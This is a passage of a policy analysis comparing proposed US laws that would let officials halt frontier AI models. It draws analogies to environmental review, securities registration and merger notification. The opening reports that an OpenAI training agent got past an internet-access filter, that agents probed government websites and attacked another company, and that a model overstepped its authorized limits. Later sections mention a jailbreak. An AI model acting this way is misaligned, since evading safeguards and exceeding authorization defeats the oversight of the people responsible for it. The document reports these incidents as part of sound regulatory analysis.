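On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had put a two-week pause on reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for deployment, Axios reported that month in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In *Path to Astra*, published in September, OpenAI said it had also kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until August 28. These pauses delayed training, whereas the Fable directive and the GPT-5.6 request restricted access to existing models.

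OpenAI announced a broader pause in September. On September 20, an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI stopped that run and then said it would pause all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place.

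On September 28, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to Reuters' account of that report, OpenAI's own tests had found that the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorized to do.

The reported reasons for OpenAI's decisions are incidents and test results, not a disclosure law. SB 53 could still have had some influence, because it requires OpenAI to follow its published framework. On August 7, for example, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September, had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability. Reuters reported that OpenAI paused any internal work on the model that did not meet its strengthened controls. If OpenAI's framework required those controls, continuing without them might have violated California law.

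But OpenAI had a safety framework before SB 53 made compliance compulsory, and it had other strong reasons to be careful after its agents attacked another company. Any incident reports it sent to California are confidential, so the public record cannot settle the question.

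## Bills in Congress that would add a power to block a model

The Commerce Department used export controls, which Congress had not designed for that purpose, to force Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026. Several bills and company proposals would create federal rules for frontier models, and some include a power to halt a model. None had become law by early December 2026.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

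Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on September 29, 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53. Under the bill, the Department of Energy would set up a program to test AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The bill is weaker than the "pre-market approvals" described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

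Section 4 would require developers to take part in the program and give the department whatever it requests for it, which may include code, training data and model weights. A developer that did not comply could not deploy its system, and each day of violation would carry a penalty of at least $1 million. The department would test the system and give the developer a formal report on the risks. But the bill sets no pass mark and gives the department no power to refuse a release, so a developer that cooperated could deploy its model whatever the test results.

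The bill could still cause delays. It does not define "participate", so the department could argue that a developer has not participated until the tests are finished, and the bill sets no deadline for finishing them. On that reading, a shortage of testers would keep models off the market. Requests for material could also hold up a release, because a company might be reluctant to hand over its weights, and the bill has no rules on how the department must protect them.

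The results would mainly inform Congress. Within 360 days of enactment, the Energy Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight, including licensing requirements. The department would also develop options for dealing with superintelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks and could escape human control), "including potential nationalization". Hawley said the bill would leave Congress and the public "better informed about potential risks". The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

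Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blog post, accepts that the bill gives the department no formal oversight power but calls the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would turn into active regulation. Its sponsors would probably not deny this, since the bill asks for licensing proposals. The post also notes that the bill provides no new funding, a more practical problem for a program that has to test the world's most advanced models.

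Daniel Ho of Stanford University has argued that testing before deployment is important but "not enough", and that developers should also report harm afterwards. The bill does not require this reporting. Blumenthal defended the bill by saying that AI companies had rushed unsafe products to market, which is a better argument for requiring companies to pass a test than for only requiring them to take one.

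In June 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory testing before release. Such a mandate can delay a launch until the tests are done, but the tester can block the model only if the law also requires a passing result or gives the tester a veto.

### The FRONTIER Act's disclosure duties

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. They later split it into separate bills (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23.

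The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three tiers of companies, with more duties at each tier:

| Tier | Test | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports, incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Framework, yearly compliance audit, disclosure statement, summaries of risks from internal use |
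| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Continuing assessment by a licensed reviewer |

The middle tier would catch well-funded start-ups with modest revenue, which California and New York exempt from their heaviest duties.

Most of these duties come from the state laws. A developer could publish its transparency report on launch day, as in California. It would need a basic disclosure statement on file to develop or operate a frontier model, as in New York.

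The FRONTIER Act is stricter than SB 53 in three ways that could affect a release. First, a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks. These requirements might even make a developer commit to withholding a model above a certain level of risk, though a company would probably argue that the bill lets officials regulate only what a framework describes.

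Developers would also have to report more incidents, and do so within 72 hours. These would include theft of a model's weights and loss of control, even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report many of the losses of control alleged in California's lawsuit.

The third difference is in enforcement. Each day of a violation could cost a developer up to $1 million, and the U.S. Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction to enforce the disclosure section. Because that section requires developers to follow their own frameworks, a court could apparently block a release that would violate the developer's framework. But the developer could weaken the framework first, since the bill copies California's 30-day rule for explaining changes.

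### Licensed reviewers

The very largest developers would also have to hire an *independent verification organization*, a private reviewer licensed by the Under Secretary. To get a license, a reviewer would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit an assessment plan that the Under Secretary found adequate in every part.

Illinois's auditors will check only compliance, but these reviewers would also judge whether a company's framework and safeguards are good enough. The standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This is much more demanding than a compliance check, but much harder to apply consistently. Two competent reviewers could easily disagree about how to weigh faster medical research against a small chance of a pandemic.

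A reviewer would report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it was responding to any recommendations, and the reviewer would then have seven days to judge whether the response was adequate. If the reviewer decided that new information had invalidated an earlier favorable finding, it would also have to report that within seven days. The reviewer's assessments would cover internal use as well as released models.

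None of this would stop a launch, because the developer would not need a favorable report before deploying a model. The bill also does not directly require the developer to follow the reviewer's recommendations, although the Under Secretary's regulations would have to address when corrective action is mandatory.

Reviewers would have some reason to be strict, because the Under Secretary would have to revoke the license of a reviewer that approved inadequate safeguards. But the developer would choose its own reviewer, and victims of a catastrophe could sue the reviewer only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

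### How an emergency order would work

Section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an *imminent catastrophic risk*. The bill defines catastrophic risk much as SB 53 does, with the same thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage.

The Secretary's power to act may be broader than the word "imminent" suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Read literally, these definitions would let the Secretary act against a model that creates such a chance today, even if the disaster might be years away. A developer would argue that this reading makes "imminent" meaningless.

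The Secretary can issue a *provisional order* based on a preliminary determination that a model is too dangerous. He must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but he can skip this if he explains in writing that the risk is too imminent. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it.

If the developer receives the order that day, it has until March 11 to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must then hold the hearing and rule within 30 days, so by April 10 at the latest. He must show the developer the information he relied on and prove that "adequate evidence" supports the order. But he makes the final decision, and he can choose the official who conducts the hearing.

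The provisional order lapses by April 15 unless the Secretary has replaced it with a *final order*. A final order requires a written finding with its factual basis, and a technical assessment if the department has published relevant methods. It lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts. The Secretary must lift an order once the risk has passed, and has 14 days to answer a developer's request to lift it.

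The developer generally cannot challenge the provisional order in court until there is a final order, unless it claims that the law itself is unconstitutional. It could therefore lose about six weeks of sales before any judge considered the evidence. After the final order, it can sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and appeal to the D.C. Circuit. The court can set aside a final order that is arbitrary or unlawful, but it would not decide afresh whether the model was dangerous. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

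The Secretary could use an emergency order to delay a model's release or its development, including by halting a training run. The order would normally also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who broke an order willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

### From a warning to an order

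The FRONTIER Act would connect disclosure to a decision more closely than any of the state laws. A licensed reviewer that concludes a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours so that he can consider an emergency order. Incident reports and the regular summaries of risks from internal use would go to the Under Secretary, whom the Secretary would have to consult before making a finding.

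However, the Secretary would not have to act on a referral. The bill sets no deadline for responding and does not require him to explain a decision not to act. If he ignored a warning, the model would stay on the market, and if he issued an order but did nothing more, the order would lapse. The developer would therefore benefit from his inaction at both stages, unlike under the license requirement for Fable 5.

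The bill would also make Section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The sponsors introduced the bill about six weeks after the Fable directive. Duncan (2026) reports that a bipartisan group of House members had by then demanded an explanation of the directive and asked whether other companies should expect the same treatment.

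This clause might not have protected Anthropic. It applies only to actions based wholly or substantially on imminent catastrophic risk, and Commerce could say it was restricting a model to keep it from foreign military intelligence. A court would then have to decide what the government's real reason was.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In autumn 2026 Anthropic gave members of Congress its own draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would require developers to test models, publish safety plans and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each developer and have 72 hours to report an "imminent enumerated risk".

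The government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other agency could suspend it.

Both proposals let a federal court in Washington review the evidence, but at different times. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce stops the model first, and the developer later has to persuade a judge that the decision was unreasonable. Under Anthropic's draft, the model stays available until Commerce persuades a judge to block it. The party asking for an injunction ordinarily has the burden of proof, so Commerce would presumably need stronger evidence for an injunction than for a provisional order.

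The difference in speed may be small in a clear emergency, because federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, sometimes before hearing from the other side. The difference matters more when the evidence is disputed, as it was with Fable. Commerce might have struggled to convince a judge that the jailbreak Amazon found created a near-term risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce could have withdrawn the model before arguing its case.

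Anthropic has an obvious interest in making such orders harder to get, because it lost two models to such an order. But requiring a judge's agreement also helps prevent a Secretary from using the power against a company the administration dislikes, a risk the FRONTIER Act only partly addresses. The drawback is that a model stays on the market when officials are right about it but cannot yet prove it.

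| Question | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the process? | Starting to train a covered system; deployment | Training, deployment or an incident; for a halt, an imminent catastrophic risk | A new model or an incident; for a halt, a near-term risk of catastrophic harm |
| What must the developer do? | Join the testing program and hand over requested material before deployment | File a disclosure statement before development; publish a transparency report by deployment | Test its models, publish safety plans and report on new models |
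| Who judges? | The department reports on the risks but does not rule on release | The developer first; reviewers and Commerce later | The developer first; evaluators, Commerce and a judge later |
| What if the authority is silent? | Release goes ahead, unless taking part means finishing the tests | Release goes ahead, and any emergency order lapses | Release goes ahead |
| Who can stop the model? | Nobody, if the developer has cooperated | The Commerce Secretary; a court, for breaches of the disclosure section | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |

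### The override of state laws

Critics of the Obernolte-Trahan proposals have mostly attacked their effect on state law. The June draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* quotes Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO labor federation, as saying that preventing states from acting was "not acceptable". Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that state lawmakers had held technology companies accountable while Congress stalled.

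Representative Ted Lieu and the other Democrats leading a House commission on AI said the draft could not be the basis for productive dialogue (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). A safety group separately objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

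The sponsors reply that one national standard is better than a patchwork of state rules. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office says the FRONTIER Act will protect Americans from catastrophic risk while giving developers "clear rules of the road". This argument is stronger for the FRONTIER Act than it was for the draft, because it would override a narrower set of state laws. The Act would replace state rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports with federal duties that are mostly stricter, though its override has no end date.

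The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 as state laws the bill would preempt. States could keep general laws that do not single out AI developers, so California could probably still bring a case like its unfair-competition suit against OpenAI.

The bill would also stop states from requiring an outside certificate or approval before release, like the one in the June 2024 version of SB 1047. It is less clear whether the bill would stop a state from banning unreasonably dangerous releases, as New York's legislature tried to do, because such a ban is not a rule about disclosure, audits or incident reports. Developers would argue that the ban conflicts with the purpose of a national standard.

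Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on the same three subjects, according to Baker Botts.

### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Any bills not passed before the new Congress takes office in January will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill had made little progress by June 2026, when LegisLetter's *S. 2938* still listed its latest action as its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. LegiScan's *US HB9925* shows that the FRONTIER Act went to two House committees. Saxena reports that Obernolte told an audience in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and that a combined package might be eligible for a floor vote in December. By mid-November the FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities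 And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

Trahan was by then rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. That would address much of the criticism from unions and advocacy groups, and might let New York or California bring back a ban on dangerous releases. The new version would also add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors.

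Anthropic's draft remained private and had no announced sponsor. Newsquawk, citing Punchbowl, reports that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were close to proposing a separate bill on AI safety when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. The reported disagreements were over mandatory risk disclosure and giving the Commerce Department continuing power to seek injunctions.

Other members want to go further. Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut down their systems. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown, but only when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until the government set up an agency to protect the public. It is the only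 one of these bills that would halt development across the industry without a finding about a particular model. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in the House and has proposed safety standards with independent verification and fines.

President Trump would probably resist most of these ideas. In September he dismissed AI companies' own calls for a slowdown and called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports. Democrats will have 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate on a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses.

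## Environmental review: a disclosure law that delays projects

California, New York and Illinois make AI developers disclose information without making them wait before a release. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Nixon signed on January 1, 1970, is also a disclosure law, but it can delay a mine or a railway for years. Before approving a major project, a federal agency must study the environmental effects and publish what it finds, though it does not have to choose the least harmful option.

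### How the courts read the Act

The main document under NEPA is the *environmental impact statement*, in which the agency describes a project's significant effects and compares the alternatives, including abandoning the project. The Act has no general clause letting people sue over a bad statement, so it was unclear at first whether an agency would face any consequences for writing one.

The Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed nuclear power plants, tested this early. Its rules let the boards that held licensing hearings ignore environmental issues unless somebody raised them. In hearings announced before March 4, 1971, fourteen months after the Act took effect, nobody could raise any environmental issue except radiation. A group concerned about the Calvert Cliffs plant, then under construction in Maryland, joined a challenge to these rules. The commission replied that the country urgently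 needed electricity and that it wanted to avoid unreasonable delays.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, rejected this defense in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971). It held that NEPA "creates judicially enforceable duties" and that delay and cost did not excuse an agency from the procedure. But it thought judges could probably overturn the agency's final decision only if the agency had weighed costs and benefits arbitrarily or clearly neglected the environment. According to Wikipedia's article on the case, the commission stopped licensing nuclear plants for eighteen months while it rewrote its rules.

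In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Supreme Court confirmed that NEPA controls only procedure, writing that it "merely prohibits uninformed - rather than unwise - agency action". The case concerned a proposed ski resort that threatened a herd of mule deer. The Court wrote that the government could have approved the resort even if it expected to lose the whole herd, as long as it had studied and disclosed the effects.

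### From a published study to a stopped project

A company needs a federal permit to open a copper mine on federal land, and digging without one would be illegal even if NEPA did not exist.

NEPA requires the agency to complete a study before it issues the permit. Most federal decisions need very little review. The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025) estimates that at least 95 percent fall into categories that agencies have already found to be harmless. About 4 percent need a shorter document called an environmental assessment, and 1 percent or less need a full impact statement. A large mine would probably need the full statement. The agency announces the study, publishes a draft, collects comments and publishes a final version. The company cannot dig until this process is finished.

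Once the agency approves the mine, opponents can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging federal agencies. They need a concrete interest of their own, but courts count harm to recreation and scenery, so hikers who use the land may qualify. Opponents can win by showing that the agency overlooked an important effect or failed to deal with a relevant comment, without having to show that the mine is a bad idea.

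If the mine's opponents win, the court ordinarily sets the approval aside. It can also leave the approval in place while the agency corrects the study or, less commonly, issue an injunction ordering the company to stop work. A company that loses its approval needs a new one before it can mine. The agency may correct the study and approve the same mine, and the opponents can then sue over the new study.

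The possibility of a lawsuit can also delay a project when nobody sues. Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued in a 2025 opinion that agencies afraid of litigation take more time and write longer statements. Lawsuits appear to be rare overall but more common for major projects. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that opponents litigate about 1 in 450 NEPA decisions, but nearly all of those decisions are minor. It also cites a 2023 study by Michael Bennon and David Wilson, which found that 28 percent of selected major infrastructure projects that needed full statements ended up in court.

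### The Methow Valley ski resort

The resort in the *Robertson* case shows how these steps add up. Methow Recreation needed a permit from the U.S. Forest Service to build it on Sandy Butte, a mountain in a national forest in Washington State.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1978 | Methow Recreation applies for a permit |
| 1982 | The Forest Service circulates a draft impact statement |
| July 5, 1984 | After releasing the final statement, the Forest Service decides to issue a permit for a 16-lift resort |
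| July 21, 1986 | The company receives the permit, almost a month after a trial court upholds the decision |
| 1987 | An appeals court finds the statement inadequate |
| May 1, 1989 | The Supreme Court reverses the appeals court |

Four organizations appealed the 1984 decision to the chief of the Forest Service, who rejected their appeal after a hearing, and then they sued. The appeals court agreed that the statement listed ways to protect the deer and the valley's air without developing any of them, and held that the government had to do so before granting a permit. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that an agency must discuss such measures in reasonable detail but need not have a finished plan.

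The government therefore won, eleven years after the application. The permit only let the company submit a master plan, which needed another environmental analysis and another approval before construction could start, and nobody ever built the resort.

Some of this delay had causes other than NEPA. The Forest Service held back the final statement after 1982 because Congress was considering whether to protect Sandy Butte as wilderness. The 1984 decision only authorized competitive bids to choose a developer, so that choice may have taken up some of the next two years.

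### How long the studies take

*Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) covers 1,903 final statements and was published by the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA. The median time from the notice announcing a study to the final statement was 3.2 years for statements finished from 2010 to 2018 and 2.8 years for those finished from 2019 to 2024.

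| Year of final statement | Median time | Finished within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3.6 years | 24% |
| 2020 | 3.0 years | 30% |
| 2021 | 2.5 years | 39% |
| 2022 | 2.8 years | 41% |
| 2023 | 2.5 years | 33% |
| 2024 | 2.2 years | 41% |

The council prefers the median to the average because a few extreme cases pull the average up. Agencies finished 118 of the statements within a year but took between 13 and 14 years to finish 15 others.

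The data don't show that NEPA adds 2.2 years of delay to a typical large project. The 2.2 years includes time when work stopped because the company changed its plans, money ran out or Congress intervened. The years that Sandy Butte spent waiting for Congress would have counted in full. A project may also need several other permits at the same time, so it might have waited just as long without the study. The sample also includes agencies' own regulations and land management plans, and there may have been no company waiting for those.

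The figures also omit some delay. They stop at the final statement, so they don't count any lawsuit that follows. The council excluded statements that agencies withdrew or canceled, and studies still in progress could not appear, so a company that gave up after six years would not be in the data. After the final statement, agencies took a median of another 2.8 months to decide. The council's rules required a wait of only 30 days, so something else usually delayed the decision.

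People can make the same mistake about individual cases. Two lawyers who represented a mining association in the Supreme Court write in Bloomberg Law that NEPA delays and litigation set back the Kensington gold mine in Alaska by 17 years. But the Kensington lawsuit that reached the Supreme Court in 2009 was about a Clean Water Act permit. David Adelman and colleagues, whom the Congressional Research Service cites on the other side of the debate, call it a "myth" that federal permitting causes most project delays.

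### Limits on the delay

The Supreme Court has made it harder to get an injunction under NEPA. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), environmental groups wanted to restrict the Navy's use of sonar in training off southern California, because it could harm whales and the Navy had not prepared a full impact statement. Lower courts had granted restrictions because irreparable harm was possible. The Supreme Court held that the harm must be likely, and that even if it was, the public interest in training sailors outweighed the harm to whales.

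*Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010) concerned alfalfa that Monsanto had genetically modified to survive weedkiller. The Department of Agriculture had allowed farmers to plant it freely without first preparing an impact statement. A trial court set aside that decision and banned nearly all planting until the department completed the statement. The Supreme Court struck down the ban because a breach of NEPA does not automatically justify an injunction and a court should not issue one if a milder remedy is enough.

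Monsanto's victory did not by itself allow new planting. Nobody had appealed the part of the ruling that set the department's decision aside, so new planting still needed the department's permission. The department lifted the restrictions in early 2011, after completing the statement. Opponents of a project that needs approval can often do without an injunction, because a court can cancel the approval. But the Navy was running its own exercises, with no private company's permit to cancel, so the environmental groups needed an injunction to limit the sonar.

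In 2023 Congress gave agencies two years to complete an impact statement and one year to complete an environmental assessment. It also limited impact statements to 150 pages, or 300 for extraordinarily complex projects, not counting appendices. An agency that can't meet its deadline can extend it after consulting the applicant, but only by as much time as it needs. In 2025 Congress let project sponsors pay a fee for a faster review, with a one-year deadline for an impact statement.

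If an agency misses its deadline, the company can ask a court to set a new one, normally no more than 90 days away, but it does not automatically get its permit. In February 2024 Signal Peak Energy, which wanted to expand a coal mine in Montana, asked a court to enforce the two-year limit. That August the court ruled the request premature because the government might still meet the deadline or extend it. The agency issued its statement in June 2025. It is too early to say how much the deadlines have helped, because work on many of the statements finished in 2024 began before the deadlines existed.

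The Supreme Court set the latest limit in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, decided on May 29, 2025. In 2020, a group of Utah counties had applied to the Surface Transportation Board to build an 88-mile railway from the oil-rich Uinta Basin to the national rail network. Law Week Colorado's *Supreme Court Reinstates Approval of Uinta Basin Railway* explains that new railways need the board's approval. The board approved the line in 2021 after producing an environmental impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. Environmental groups and a Colorado county argued that the board should also have examined the effects of the extra drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The D.C. Circuit agreed and invalidated the approval in 2023.

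The Supreme Court reversed that ruling 8–0. It held that judges reviewing these statements owe agencies "substantial" deference (Kranz and Perls, 2025, *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*). An agency also need not study the effects of other projects separate in time or place. Kavanaugh called the Act a "procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock" (Perkins Coie, *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*).

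A project may also now keep its approval despite a flaw in the statement. Kavanaugh wrote that a court need not set an approval aside unless there is reason to think that a better study might have changed the agency's decision. Bloomberg Law's *Deference Is King, Downstream Effects Are Dead Post-Seven County* predicts that this will let more projects proceed even when judges find errors. The justices disagreed about how much the ruling changed the law, and lower courts probably will too. Kavanaugh called the ruling a "course correction", while Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who agreed with the result, thought it followed from earlier cases (Fredrikson quotes both).

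### The missing permit for AI models

NEPA can delay a private project because the project already needs federal approval. Mining, nuclear and railway laws forbid the work until an agency approves it, and NEPA makes that approval depend on a published study. The project cannot lawfully proceed while the study is unfinished or after a court has set the approval aside.

Releasing an AI model generally requires no federal permit or other government decision, so if a developer publishes a poor transparency report under SB 53, a court has no approval to cancel. Opponents could not challenge the report under the Administrative Procedure Act, because the act covers the decisions of federal agencies and the developer wrote the report. They also could not sue for penalties under SB 53, because only California's Attorney General can do that.

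NEPA can still affect AI companies' construction projects. A data center on federal land, for example, may need an environmental study before it is built. Waiting for the study could slow AI development by limiting the supply of computing power, but the study would cover the building's effects on land, air and water, not what the models inside it can do.

For 18 days in June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was in a position more like the copper mine's, because Anthropic needed a Commerce Department license to give foreign nationals access to the model. If a statute had required Commerce to publish an adequate safety study before granting that license, and had let outsiders challenge the study in court, this disclosure duty could have delayed foreign users' access.

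## Securities, mergers and chemicals: filing first, then waiting

Three American laws require a company to send information to a federal agency and then wait for a period set by Congress before it can sell shares to the public, complete a large merger or make a new chemical. These laws impose the wait themselves, whereas an environmental study can delay a mine only because the mine already needs a permit. The three laws differ most in what happens if the agency has not responded by the end of the period.

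### Selling shares under the Securities Act

The Securities Act of 1933 requires a company that offers shares to the public to file a *registration statement*, which describes its business, finances, managers and main risks. Most of it becomes the prospectus that investors receive. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can review the statement before sales begin.

The SEC judges whether the disclosure is adequate, not whether the shares are a good investment. A company with no revenue and a poor business plan can sell shares if its prospectus describes its situation accurately. Section 23 of the Securities Act makes it unlawful to tell buyers that the SEC has approved the shares.

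In addition to requiring publication, the act bars a company from selling the shares until the registration statement is in effect (section 5), as the SEC explains in a rule in the Federal Register (2025). Under section 8(a), which govinfo reproduces, the statement takes effect on the twentieth day after filing, or earlier if the SEC decides. A company that filed on March 1 could therefore start selling on March 21, even if nobody at the SEC had read the statement.

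Some filings have no waiting period. For example, a registration on Form S-8, which companies use to offer shares to their own employees, takes effect as soon as the company files it (eCFR, *Immediate effectiveness of certain registration statements and post-effective amendments*, 2026).

### How companies turn off the 20-day clock

The 20-day rule favours the company if the SEC is silent, but companies going public normally give up this advantage by putting a standard paragraph, called a *delaying amendment*, on the cover of the registration statement. According to LegalFix's *§ 230.473*, this paragraph postpones the effective date until the company files another amendment invoking the 20-day rule or the SEC picks a date.

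While the clock is stopped, SEC staff can read the statement and send comments, such as a request to explain a risk more clearly. The company revises the document, sometimes several times. Once the staff are satisfied, the company asks the SEC to *accelerate* the registration, which means making it effective at a time the company chooses. The staff review only some registration statements, and a company whose filing they don't review can get through quickly.

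One reason to give up the automatic date is the share price. A company and its banks usually set the price just before sales begin, because they can't know three weeks ahead what investors will pay. If the company changes the price substantially after filing, it has to amend the statement, which restarts the 20 days. The SEC says acceleration lets companies time their offerings to market conditions.

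Companies also take a risk if they go ahead while SEC staff still have objections. The SEC could start proceedings to suspend the registration, and investors who lost money could sue over false statements in it.

A delaying amendment makes the 20-day waiting period work much like prior approval, because the company can't sell the shares until the SEC acts. Unlike a drug company seeking approval, though, the company can opt out by removing the amendment.

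During the partial government shutdown of January 2019, the SEC division that reviews securities registrations had few staff and could not accelerate any filings. The law firm Olshan, in *Time To Use Rule 473(b) and Remove the Section 8(a) Delaying Amendment*, suggested that companies consider removing the delaying amendment so that their registrations would take effect automatically 20 days later. Olshan's *SEC Updates Guidance for Issuers to Launch their IPOs During the Federal* reports that SEC guidance let companies going public during a shutdown use this route with a price range instead of a final price. SEC staff warned companies with unanswered staff comments to fix the problems before removing the amendment.

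While the government was shut down, the SEC had almost no reviewers and could delay a determined company by only about three weeks. If the law had required approval, the company would have had to wait for the government to reopen.

In normal times, securities lawyers usually tell a company going public to expect the SEC staff's first comments about four weeks after filing, which is longer than the statutory 20 days. The total time depends on the number of rounds of comments and how quickly the company answers them.

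### What the SEC can refuse and what it can stop

The SEC's control over timing gives it some influence over more than disclosure. When deciding whether to accelerate a registration, it must consider the public interest and the protection of investors as well as the quality of the information (OpenJurist, *15 USC 77h*). The SEC's rule on acceleration, reproduced by eCFR, lists situations in which it may refuse to accelerate, including when a company has not made a genuine effort to write a concise, readable prospectus.

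In 2012 the Carlyle Group, a private equity firm, planned to adopt a clause requiring its investors to settle disputes through arbitration instead of in court. Carlyle disclosed the clause but dropped it after SEC staff indicated that they did not expect to accelerate the registration with it included. The SEC said in September 2025 that such clauses would no longer affect its decisions on acceleration.

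The SEC can also formally intervene in two ways. Under section 8(b), it can stop a registration from taking effect if the statement is plainly incomplete or inaccurate. Under section 8(d), it can issue a *stop order* at any time, even after sales have begun, if the statement contains an untrue statement of a material fact or leaves out a required one. The SEC must first notify the company and offer it a hearing within 15 days, according to the text on govinfo.

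A stop order lasts only until the company corrects the statement. The SEC therefore can't use one to keep a bad investment off the market permanently, although an accurate description might put off enough buyers to end the offering.

Until September 2025, a single SEC commissioner could freeze a share offering that the staff had cleared, just by voting to review the staff's decision. An aggrieved outsider could do the same by filing notice of a petition. The SEC ended this automatic suspension for share offerings because companies often start selling as soon as a registration takes effect, and a freeze would disrupt the sales. The full commission now decides each time whether to suspend the staff's decision, and sales can continue until it does.

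Small offerings under an exemption called Regulation A have a stricter default. The company files a shorter document, but it can't sell the securities until the SEC has *qualified* the offering, and no 20-day rule lets the sale go ahead if the SEC doesn't act. A small company with less to disclose could therefore wait longer than a large one if the SEC stopped working.

### Notifying a merger

American antitrust law banned mergers that may substantially lessen competition long before it required companies to report them in advance. Companies often completed a questionable merger before officials could examine it. The government then had to sue, and even when it won, courts were often unwilling to break up a company that had already combined its operations. Congress passed the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act in 1976 so that officials could act before the merger, according to the Federal Trade Commission's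 *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025*.

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, the buyer and seller in most deals above a certain value must both file forms with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice. The two agencies decide which of them will investigate if a deal looks suspicious. The companies usually have to wait 30 days, or 15 days for a cash offer to shareholders or a sale out of bankruptcy. If the agencies do nothing in that time, the companies can complete the deal.

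An agency with concerns can issue a *second request*, a demand for more documents and data, before the first 30 days end. The companies then can't merge until 30 days after both have substantially complied. If the agency hasn't acted by then, they can go ahead.

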